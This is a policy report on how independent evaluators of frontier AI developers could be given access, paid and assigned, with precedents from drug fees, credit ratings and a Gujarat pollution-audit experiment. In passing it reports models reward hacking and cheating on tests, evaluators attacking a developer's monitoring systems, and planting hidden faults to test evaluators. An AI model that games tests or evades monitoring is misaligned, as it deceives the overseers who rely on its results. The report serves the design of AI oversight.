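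Felstead thinks that most safety collaboration would probably survive a challenge. The risk depends on what exactly the companies agree to.

| Arrangement | Likely treatment, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Designing and running safety tests together | Rule of reason; probably lawful |
| Exchanging incident reports and technical findings | Probably lawful, unless they reveal commercial plans |
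| Agreeing not to undercut one another, to protect safety budgets | Price fixing; illegal in itself |
| A shared auditor whose finding at one company obliges all to pause | Possibly an output restriction, though companies could argue for the rule of reason |
| A pause required by law | No violation |

Developers can share an evaluator's bill without setting prices together, but coordinating its schedule poses a less obvious risk to competition. To have staff ready, a shared evaluator must know when each developer plans to release a model, and Felstead warns that sharing information such as projected release dates could soften competition. The evaluator would have to keep each developer's dates from the others, even when explaining to one of them why its evaluation must wait.

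Some developers have cooperated anyway. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. But an investigation is expensive even for a company that has done nothing wrong, and Felstead's main concern is that uncertainty alone may deter companies from cooperating. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) added to that uncertainty in December 2024, when they withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines had included "safety zones" for some collaborations, such as those whose partners together held no more than 20% of the market, though these zones would probably not have covered the leading AI developers.

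Felstead proposes three kinds of remedy:

- Congress could widen the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already guarantees the rule of reason for contractual research ventures and lets those that notify the authorities limit damages to actual losses. It excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead would add an exception for safety pauses that are transparent, time-limited and open to review.
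- Congress could copy the antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a version for frontier AI risks.
- The two agencies could issue new guidelines with a safe harbour for AI safety research. This would be quicker, but private plaintiffs could still sue, and a new administration could change its mind.

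After Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety conversations, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, and that its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write rules under a waiver.

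Former officials broadly agree that ordinary safety work is legal. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet with any frontier developer that has a concern. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests using the department's business-review process, in which companies describe a plan and ask whether the department would challenge it. Developers could use this process for a shared evaluator without waiting for Congress. The article also advises companies to consider whether a collaboration would exclude competitors, which matters if customers start to expect the pool's approval and a small developer can't join.

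Much of the legal debate concerns agreements to slow development. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that these can look like agreements to restrict output and that existing law protects them only partly. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also asked its contributors about companies slowing or coordinating the rollout of new capabilities. These concerns don't arise when five companies pay for the same test suite and each decides for itself how to respond to the results. Antitrust law is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of shared tests, though it would be a serious obstacle to a pool whose findings bound every member.

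### Is access scarcer than evaluators?

In 2024, METR staff thought companies' reluctance to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's own capacity, though they acknowledged that METR was short of capacity and could not promise thorough evaluations of every leading company at short notice. In an earlier trial with Anthropic, METR had worked under a confidentiality agreement and without the access it needed for a proper evaluation. Some useful work required few METR staff, such as commenting on a draft safety policy or placing one employee inside a company to observe. METR staff proposed that if a company offered access and METR had nobody to send, both should say publicly that METR was at fault.

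If they were right, pooling addresses the wrong shortage. The amount of evaluation a company receives is limited by the access it grants or the staff evaluators have, whichever allows less work. If a developer allows 100 person-days of work and evaluators have 300 available, doubling their staff won't increase the amount of evaluation.

Since then, capacity has become a more serious constraint. METR now finds it harder to hire people than to raise money, and its staff spent months on its November report on Anthropic. When a developer gives that much access, adding evaluators would probably increase the amount of evaluation done.

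OpenAI's access terms, however, appear to have limited evaluators more than a lack of money did. More funding would not have given SecureBio more than four days with GPT-6 Astra, or allowed METR to run the broader assessment it had proposed. At Google, Meta and xAI, which have announced no comparable embedded agreements, evaluators can't show whether they have enough people.

The 2024 diagnosis therefore still holds for most developers, but less so for Anthropic. It could suddenly stop holding if every company gave evaluators the access that Amodei and Altman promised in September. METR alone could not staff that work, and the shortage of evaluators, now hidden by limited access, would become apparent everywhere. Training evaluators takes time, so there is a case for expanding the pool before developers grant that access, even if some new staff have too little to do at first.

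### The case for voluntary schemes

Voluntary arrangements have improved quickly despite these obstacles. In 2024 METR described a trial without adequate access. By May 2026 it had published a report on the internal agents of four companies, none of which could veto it, and by November it was working inside two of them. The companies tried embedded evaluators without waiting for a legislature to define the role, and later rules could draw on whatever works.

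Terms can also vary with the work. Apollo has four months because it is studying training, internal use and monitoring, while Transluce has six weeks to examine a set of tests. A uniform rule might have given both the same unsuitable period. If an evaluator discovers halfway through that it needs different records, the two sides can change a contract much faster than a legislature can change a statute. But the developer can also use that flexibility to keep the scope narrow.

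The best argument is that a law might not secure some kinds of access. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring systems because an Anthropic employee suggested it. A law that requires a company to hand over listed documents can't easily make an engineer mention the weakness that worries her most. If disclosure is compulsory, lawyers may check every answer and supply only what the law requires. This is a prediction, though, and lawyers already review much of what evaluators publish under voluntary agreements.

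Developers also benefit from evaluation themselves. OpenAI has written that outside assessors protect it against "self-confirmation", meaning its tendency to find what it expects, and that their evidence helps it decide whether to release a model. Pressure from staff may encourage developers to accept evaluation too. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development. A company that competes for those people has a reason to be seen accepting scrutiny.

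thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's agreements partly because "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything". No law was, but the company was hardly free from pressure. It had signed the White House Accord seven weeks earlier, and ITPro reports that California sued it in the same week as the announcement, with the state's attorney general citing 80 incidents of "loss of control". Most of the progress in embedded access came within four months of the attack on Hugging Face. The agreements that expire in early 2027 will show whether OpenAI renews them when it is under less scrutiny.

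## How evaluators could be paid

A developer that pays its evaluator controls both the evaluator's income and its access to the models. Other ways of paying can protect that income, and they also affect how much testing gets done and who decides when it stops.

| Method | Who sets the budget | Who can cut it | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fee | Developer and evaluator, by contract | The developer, at renewal | Winning the next contract |
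| Cash reimbursement | Whoever decides which costs count | The payer, by rejecting or capping costs | Thorough work, but also slow work |
| Computing credits | The developer | The developer | Tests that need few queries |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Donors, when a grant ends | Work on the risks donors care about |
| Voluntary common fund | The members together | Any member, by leaving | Work that every member can accept |
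| Levy | A legislature or agency | The same body | Whatever the fund's payment rules reward |
| Insurer payment | Insurers | Insurers, or developers that go without cover | Accurate estimates of insured losses |
| Public funding | A legislature or ministry | The same body | Work on the government's priorities |

### Fees paid by the developer

A developer that hires its own evaluator needs no law and no agreement with its rivals, and the work can start as soon as both sides sign. But the evaluator's next contract depends on the company it has just assessed. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to grade their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top grade from one agency could take the same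 securities to another. Agencies gave top grades to securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors relied on those grades until the housing market collapsed. Brundage and colleagues add that an auditor competing for contracts may favour its client without realising it.

A contract can rule out the crudest kind of pressure, which is making payment depend on what the evaluator finds. The open letter that the AI Evaluator Forum published in September asks for this, and also for funding that gives evaluators confidence that they will still have money after an unflattering report. The second request is much harder to write into a contract with the company being evaluated, because the company can decline to renew without giving a reason.

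Some evaluators combine paid private work with public work that they fund themselves. Gray Swan (2026), a security company that tests models privately for AI developers, launched a public tracker of 17 safety benchmarks in December. It pays for the public tests, keeps full editorial control over them and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. Outsiders can examine the results, but a developer that dislikes its public score can still stop buying private tests. In the tracker's first results, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had the lowest rates of reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), between 0.7% and 9.5%. This finding may well be right, but readers could judge it more easily if they knew how much, if anything, each company pays Gray Swan for other work.

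### Anthropic's payments to Accenture

In its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for governments from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) called for government or pooled funding, possibly through a common industry fund, so that evaluators would not depend financially on any one developer. But three months later it announced that it would pay Accenture directly. Anthropic said there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and The Straits Times reports that it also cited the urgency of the work. According to RTTNews' *Anthropic, Accenture Partner To Advance Independent AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), developers and evaluators will probably try several funding models until pooled or public money is available.

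The main criticism concerns Accenture's other business with Anthropic. In a letter published the same day as the agreement, the AI Evaluator Forum said that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Accenture, the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, seems to fail that condition. Being a large customer may give Accenture some leverage over Anthropic. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so a damaging report on Anthropic's models could hurt its own sales.

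Anthropic's own June proposal is looser than the letter. It would require the evaluator to have no financial interest in the developer, and the individual reviewers to have no major conflicts of interest. The staff of Faculty, the Accenture business leading the work, could meet this standard even though Accenture as a whole fails the letter's.

The explanation that no better funding system existed is partly reasonable, since waiting for one would have delayed the work. But a company can give up control of its own money without waiting for its rivals. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, initially with $130 million over six years. The trust's legal entity holds the members' contracts, and nobody can end a contract early without the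 trustees' consent. The board still relies on Meta to top up the trust, but Meta can't take back money already in it if it dislikes a decision. A trust holding several years of Accenture's fees would have protected the evaluators' income in the same way, but it would not have changed Accenture's other business with Anthropic.

### Reimbursement in cash or computing credits

Under reimbursement, an evaluator does the work and somebody repays its costs. Reimbursement rules specific to AI evaluation seem rare. The main funding proposals give much more detail on who should pay than on which costs an evaluator could claim. In practice, existing support is mostly in kind. OpenAI covers Transluce's computing, and thezvi quotes OpenAI's promise to give Apollo Research the tools and computing it needs for independent tests.

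The choice between repaying costs and paying a fixed fee matters most when an evaluator finds something unexpected. Suppose an evaluator has agreed to a fixed fee of $2 million and has spent $1.7 million when it gets a strange result that would cost $800,000 to investigate. If it investigates, it loses $500,000. An evaluator whose costs are repaid would lose nothing by investigating, but it would also have no financial reason to avoid spending $800,000 on a result that plainly doesn't matter.

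A payer can choose something in between. If C is the evaluator's cost, the payment can be

A + sC,

where A is a fixed amount and s is the share of the cost that the payer covers. With s at 0, this is a fixed fee, and with s at 1 it is full reimbursement. With s at 0.75, the evaluator would have to find $200,000 of the $800,000 itself, so it would investigate if it thought the result important but not otherwise.

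Fixed fees suit predictable work, such as running an established set of coding tasks. An embedded investigation is much harder to price in advance, so the payer would do better to reimburse the evaluator's costs up to a ceiling. Even routine tests can become unpredictable, though. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often that the results needed extra checking. An evaluator on a fixed fee would have had to pay for that checking itself or skip it.

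Someone also has to check the evaluators' bills. If the developer checks them, it learns how many hours the evaluators spent on each question and can refuse to pay for a line of enquiry it dislikes. A common fund could check the same bills without having a stake in what the evaluators were investigating.

Computing credits raise fewer problems of this kind, because an evaluator can't pay salaries with them and so has little to gain by asking for too many. Credits worth $1 million at list price may also cost the developer much less to provide. However, the developer decides how many to provide. An evaluator that needs eight runs to measure how consistently an agent behaves, but has credits for only two, will have to publish a weaker result.

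A common fund could buy the computing for evaluations, but much of its money would go straight back to the developers as payment for using their models. It makes more sense for developers to supply the computing free, under a rule that sets a minimum amount.

### Donors

An evaluator funded by philanthropy can work without charging the developer, as METR does. MINT Research reports that AVERI, a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, took no payment for its audit at Google DeepMind and refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives.

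Koivula and Tlaie consider donations too unpredictable and too small to support a larger system. It is also odd for charities to pay to check the products of companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres. METR's recent fundraising shows that donors can provide a good deal of money, but they can also stop when a grant ends, and no one else is obliged to fund the evaluator.

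Critics say that donor funding also makes evaluators dependent. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members belong to one network that grew with money from effective altruism. This movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk. He also points to people who connect the organisations. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs another Forum member, Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy.

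These connections make agreement between METR and Transluce about a model weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected groups, though the connections don't show that anyone has changed a finding. Donors who worry about catastrophes have no obvious reason to want a reassuring report, so any bias from their money would more likely lead evaluators to overstate dramatic dangers or neglect ordinary ones.

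According to The Straits Times, critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. A donor with a stake in one developer could want a favorable report on that company and a critical one on its rivals. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives, which helps, but this policy doesn't cover outside investors. An evaluator could address this by publishing its large donors' holdings in AI companies.

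### A fee per test or a flat levy

If developers are to pay, they can pay for each test or pay a fixed annual fee regardless of how many tests they undergo. In an example with invented figures, a developer is considering four tests of a model. Each test costs the evaluator $1 million and the developer $400,000 in staff time and delay. Each additional test is worth less than the one before, and its total value to everyone, including the developer, is five times its value to the developer alone.

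| Test | Benefit to the developer | Benefit to everyone | Developer's net gain with a $1 million fee | Developer's net gain if it has already paid a levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3 million | $15 million | $1.6 million | $2.6 million |
| 2 | $1.5 million | $7.5 million | $0.1 million | $1.1 million |
| 3 | $0.6 million | $3 million | −$0.8 million | $0.2 million |
| 4 | $0.3 million | $1.5 million | −$1.1 million | −$0.1 million |

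All four tests are worth doing, because each benefits everyone by more than its full cost of $1.4 million. With a fee, the developer accepts only two of them. With a levy, it also accepts the third, because another test no longer costs it any money. It still declines the fourth because of the staff time and delay, which no payment scheme can remove. Getting that test done would take a legal requirement, or a way of giving access that involves less staff time and delay.

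A levy shifts some of the reluctance to test from developers to the fund's administrator. Once the year's money is in, each further test takes $1 million out of a fixed budget, so the administrator has a reason to stop early. Developers have no reason to hold back when a test is free, so the administrator also has to turn down tests that they would like but that are not worth $1 million to anybody.

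Kalkar and colleagues propose an option between these two, in which each company's fee would depend on its band of expected work. The bands would take account of the company's model families, major changes to them, the access needed and the complexity of the assessment. A developer would then pay nothing extra for another test within its band, but a company with much more to evaluate would still pay more.

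### The AI Assessment Fund

In July 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed a voluntary AI Assessment Fund, to which the leading companies would each contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Capital spending at the top companies ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion at the time, so each would have paid about $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with what large American listed companies pay for their audits. They suggest that the Frontier Model Forum could provide the initial funding, perhaps by enlarging its existing AI Safety Fund, and that donors could add more.

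With a percentage, the members don't have to negotiate a new budget every year, and the fund grows with the industry. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025. If all of it counted, 0.05% would be about $360 million, or an average of $90 million per company. That would cover the $230 million pooled programme of mostly embedded work in the earlier invented example, with $130 million left over.

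Evaluators could not put $360 million to good use immediately. At METR's highest advertised salary, it would pay for more than 700 people, while Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised evaluation organisations, including government institutes, employed only a few hundred people worldwide. A sudden increase in funding would probably raise salaries faster than it produced new evaluators. The fund would do better to spend heavily on training and secure facilities at first, and to save part of the rest.

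The contributions are still small for the companies. Anthropic expects to invest an average of $200 million a year in capacity with Accenture. Under the 0.05% formula, a company would owe that much only if it spent $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure. But the temptation to free ride is greater at $90 million than at $10 million.

### What to base contributions on

Much of the $725 billion probably wouldn't count, because it includes data centres that serve other customers, and Amazon's share also includes warehouses. Measuring capital spending can also miss the companies whose models most need testing. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing, so the spending appears in the accounts of the companies that own the machines.

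Other measures would divide the bill very differently. Suppose three companies must jointly raise $100 million a year. Company A owns data centres and rents out much of their capacity. Company B rents its computing capacity and sells a popular chatbot. Company C is small but releases many models.

| Basis | Company A | Company B | Company C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending ($90 billion, $10 billion, none) | $90 million | $10 million | $0 |
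| AI revenue ($19 billion, $30 billion, $1 billion) | $38 million | $60 million | $2 million |
| AI research spending ($20 billion, $16 billion, $4 billion) | $50 million | $40 million | $10 million |
| Number of models (4, 4, 8) | $25 million | $25 million | $50 million |

Revenue is a fair guide to what a company can afford, but a developer may use a dangerous model internally for months before earning anything from it. A large company that adds AI to its existing products would also have to decide how much of its revenue comes from AI, and it would have a strong incentive to choose a low figure.

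Research spending comes closer to measuring the creation of new risks, since a company normally spends the money before the model exists. But companies can easily relabel it. A levy on research would also make safety research more expensive unless the rule excluded it. If it did, companies would describe as much of their work as possible as safety research.

Charging by the number of models matches the evaluators' workload most closely, but it would burden Company C most, even if its models were far from the frontier. Declaring another model would also cost money, just as running another test does under a fee per test, so companies would have an incentive to call a new model an update.

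A levy to pay evaluators could adapt the threshold in Anthropic's framework. The framework's obligations would cover developers that train models with more than a certain amount of computation, if they earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The threshold decides who must comply, not who pays, but a levy could also use revenue and research spending, and charge each company based on whichever produced the larger bill. A company with little revenue and a large research budget would then still contribute.

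### Fees and funds in other industries

Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular payment model for AI, because there is little evidence on how well alternatives to payment by the audited company work. Kalkar and colleagues look for lessons in existing institutions, including some outside the financial sector.

In the United States, listed companies and broker-dealers must pay an "accounting support fee" to help fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect auditors. Those that refuse face legal action. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, oversees the board and approves its budget. Kalkar and colleagues conclude that a law could likewise make AI companies pay into a fund run by a third party.

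The PCAOB shows that companies will pay for an overseer they can't control if the law requires it. But their fees fund inspections of auditors, not the audits themselves, which each listed company still buys from a firm of its choice. The PCAOB is therefore a better precedent for supervising AI evaluators than for paying them.

Under the International Accord, clothing brands jointly pay for safety work in textile factories. The arrangement began in 2013, after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Brands that sign pay on a sliding scale, and the fees also depend on how many have signed. Kalkar and colleagues note that the arrangement relies on brands choosing to join. It also differs from AI evaluation because an AI developer would be paying for an inspection of itself, whereas the inspected factories mostly belong to the brands' suppliers. A brand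 that pays for a tough inspection therefore learns about another company's faults and can take its orders elsewhere.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies the health effects of air pollution, is funded by both the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. One committee oversees the research and another reviews the results, each independent of the sponsors and of the other. Despite its industry funding, the institute published a reanalysis in 2000 that largely confirmed earlier findings linking fine particles in the air to higher death rates. Those findings supported regulations that much of industry opposed. Neither kind of sponsor can stop all the funding by itself, though losing either would harm the institute.

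This is probably the closest match for research on new AI tests. It fits less well when an evaluator must judge one company's product before release, because air pollution research seldom determines whether a particular car can go on sale.

### Drug-review fees and the regulator

The best-studied precedent is the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, under which pharmaceutical companies help pay for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their drugs. A company pays a fee when it applies, whether or not the agency approves the drug, and pays annual fees for drugs already on the market. These fees now cover roughly two thirds of the cost of the agency's drug reviews. Kalkar and colleagues like the model because those who want to sell a product pay for checking it, while a public agency decides whether to approve it.

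The fees clearly influenced how fast the FDA worked. Congress has to renew them every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry, including review deadlines. Review times roughly halved in the first decade. The agency used the money to hire many more reviewers, so it could speed up reviews without necessarily making them less careful.

Whether the arrangement made drugs less safe is disputed. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that the FDA approved unusually many drugs in the two months before a deadline, and that these drugs were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA staff challenged the data, and the researchers corrected some of it but stood by their main conclusion. An earlier General Accounting Office report, *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other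 Agency Activities* (2002), found that 3.1% of new drugs approved in the seven years before the fees began were later withdrawn, compared with 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after. Withdrawals are too rare for such a small difference to be strong evidence either way.

If the critics are right, the harm came mainly from the deadlines attached to the money. AI developers would have at least as much reason to ask for deadlines in return for a levy, since they release models far more often than drug companies release drugs. A fund could reduce this pressure by setting the size of the levy and the length of evaluations in separate rules, so that companies don't negotiate the two together.

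### A compulsory fund for licensed evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues combine several of these precedents into a plan for paying licensed independent verification organisations. They argue that companies should bear the cost because they profit from the risks they create and know the most about them. A law would require companies to pay into a common fund in advance. A separately governed administrator would collect the money, assign the work and pay the evaluators, and a public body would approve the budget and fees.

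The administrator would divide the money into five accounts:

- the main evaluations;
- a protected reserve for repeating tests and investigating incidents;
- grants for shared methods, training and new evaluators;
- public reports of combined findings;
- administration and oversight.

The protected reserve would pay for further work when an evaluation produces an unexpected result that costs, say, another $800,000 to investigate. Documented evidence of a risk would release the money, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto the work. Without such a reserve, a fund that had committed its whole budget in January could do little to investigate an incident in July.

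Evaluators would submit a plan and a price before starting, and be paid as they reached agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection or submitting the final assessment. This is essentially a fixed fee in instalments. To earn it, an evaluator would have to use staff certified in the subject and either follow the approved plan or document and justify any changes to it. Paying in stages helps small evaluators, which can't easily cover months of salaries while they wait for a final payment.

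Kalkar and colleagues would forbid paying evaluators for a favourable result or paying them extra for finding more failures. A bonus for failures could lead evaluators to report fifty trivial faults instead of spending the same time on one serious fault. Under these rules, however, an evaluator earns no more for careful work than for adequate work, so the plan adds quality reviews whose results would affect who gets future assignments.

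The fund would also become the main customer for every licensed evaluator. An evaluator that fell out with the administrator could lose most of its income, as can happen now when one falls out with a developer. The administrator would have less reason than a developer does to protect any one company's reputation, but it might dislike unusual methods or expensive investigations. Letting evaluators also accept some philanthropic or public money would give them another source of income if they lost the fund's support.

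Another option is to charge extra work to the company that caused the concern, instead of to every member of a fund. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can already require a financial firm to undergo and pay for a review by an independent "skilled person". But charging the company gives it a reason to dispute each additional review, a problem the protected reserve would avoid.

### Insurers and governments

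Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers deserves particular attention, because an insurer that has to pay for a disaster wants to know how likely the disaster is and gains nothing from an auditor that flatters the company it audits.

Insurers have less incentive to pay for evaluations when a disaster could cost far more than the policy covers. Suppose an evaluation would lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. That would save society $100 million on average, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion would save only $1 million, so it wouldn't pay $5 million for the evaluation. Insurers therefore have more reason to fund tests for common, moderate losses than for catastrophes, which are the main subject of frontier evaluation.

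Insurers also need customers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require any frontier developer that sells to them to carry explicit cover for AI risks, and that regulators decide insurers' pending requests to exclude those risks. Without such a measure, a developer that finds an insurer's tests too demanding can go without cover.

Governments already pay for tests that benefit nobody in particular. Britain's AI Security Institute receives about £66 million a year, according to Brundage and colleagues. That is roughly a quarter of what the AI Assessment Fund would raise on the full $725 billion. Developers don't pay for the institute's evaluations, so they can't punish it by withholding a fee. Anthropic has suggested that a government evaluator could eventually supplement or even replace private ones.

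Public money depends on politics, though. A government that wants its own AI companies to lead the world may not want to pay for findings that slow them down, and a new government can cut the budget in its first year. A levy avoids the annual argument over taxpayers' money, but a legislature can repeal it, and a public body may still have to approve each year's spending. A reserve equal to a year's spending would at least let evaluators finish assessments they had already started.

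## Who chooses the evaluator

Even if a common fund pays every evaluator, each developer may still choose which evaluator it uses. It can then go evaluator shopping, which means picking the evaluator it expects to be most lenient. For example, a fund might pay $2 million per assessment to whichever evaluator the developer names. This would end haggling over fees but change little else, because an evaluator that wants six assessments next year would still need developers to name it six times, and a reputation for leniency would still bring in work.

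Shopping for an evaluator can bias results even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators each have a one-in-ten chance of missing a particular danger. A developer that hires one at random gets a mistaken all-clear 10% of the time. A developer that lets all three take a preliminary look, then asks only the most reassuring one for a report, gets a mistaken all-clear 27% of the time if their errors are independent. Requiring developers to disclose every evaluator they consulted would expose this practice, but it would not stop them from choosing an evaluator on reputation alone.

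Brundage and colleagues recommend standardised terms of engagement to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators. If every contract gave the same access and publication rights, evaluators could not win work by asking for less of either, but they could still win it by testing less thoroughly.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on taking the choice of auditor away from the inspected company comes from India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year field experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state, and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollutants, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

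The scheme already had safeguards. The regulator recertified auditors every two years and could strike off any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480), too little for many auditors to have taken all the readings.

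The sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
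- Staff from independent engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

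Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants that were under the old rules, to compare the auditors' honesty in the two groups.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Soot readings that auditors placed just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Soot readings that back-checks placed there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

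"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a false reading attracts little attention. Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the soot limit, while back-checks showed that 59% did. The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a plant met the standard when the researchers assigned it there than when the plant hired it. The new rules therefore did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

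Plants under the new rules also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, they polluted 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) less on average than the other plants. The fall was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and it shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

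Only the worst polluters responded, probably because they had the most to lose from an honest report. When a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities over 70% of the time. For plants less than one and a half times over the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time.

Assignment did not noticeably increase participation. Around 30% of plants in each group filed no report in a given year, although the state could close them for not filing.

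### What pooled payment contributed

The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much pooled payment achieved by itself. No group of plants chose its own auditors under pooled payment or paid assigned auditors directly. Testing each change separately would have needed a larger sample. Duflo and colleagues reason that plants with pooled payment alone would still have shopped for favourable auditors.

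They also argue that each part needs the others. A plant can bribe its assigned auditor if nobody back-checks the audits. Back-checks are a weak deterrent if plants choose their own auditors, because a lenient auditor still gets rehired. An assigned auditor paid 24,000 rupees can't afford to take the measurements.

The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, which suggests that auditors had still been understating pollution. Firms also reported more accurately under the old rules after a back-checker had visited one of their plants under those rules. Neither comparison was part of the random design, so other causes could have contributed.

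The researchers, rather than the plants, raised the money for the pool, so the experiment did not test whether companies would pay into a fund or whether they would try to influence one they had paid for.

### What carries over to AI

The most useful finding for AI comes from the firms that worked under both sets of rules. It suggests that a careful evaluator may become less careful under a different contract, in which case checking evaluators' credentials isn't enough. Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, more of them volunteered than the researchers needed, and a visit took about a day. Only a handful of organisations do embedded work on AI, and they need weeks to learn a company's systems.

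AI evaluation also lacks a settled way to establish whether a result is correct. A back-checker in Gujarat could sample the same chimney ten days later and compare the two numbers. A fund could similarly rerun a tenth of the automated tests, if the developer kept the same version of the model available. But repeating an embedded assessment of whether a model would work against its developer would only produce a second judgment. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from results outside the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that moving from single models to systems of several agents adds many more sources of variation.

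Two careful evaluators could therefore reach different answers. Paying them to agree, as Gujarat paid auditors for matching the back-checks, would encourage each to report what it expected the other to report.

Planted faults might work better. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman in which whoever hires an inspector secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. A fund could ask a developer to train a hidden fault into a copy of its model and give the evaluator both versions. If the evaluator missed three such faults out of four, the fund would learn something about the evaluator's methods without having to know what faults the real model has. This only tests for faults that people know how to plant, and it uses up scarce evaluation time.

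The fall in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants at least once. An AI developer that faces no penalty after a bad report has much less reason to change anything.

### Credit ratings and the plan to assign raters

Credit rating agencies, which issuers of securities usually choose and pay, resemble AI evaluators more closely in two respects. Three agencies dominate the market, and it can take years to find out whether a rating was right.

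Duflo and colleagues cite two 2011 studies of how rating agencies' business interests affect their ratings. Griffin and Tang compared two teams at one agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued the ratings. The gap between the teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

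Duflo and colleagues accept that concentrated markets give inspectors better incentives, presumably because a few famous agencies would want to protect their reputations, but they conclude from recent American history that this isn't enough without oversight.

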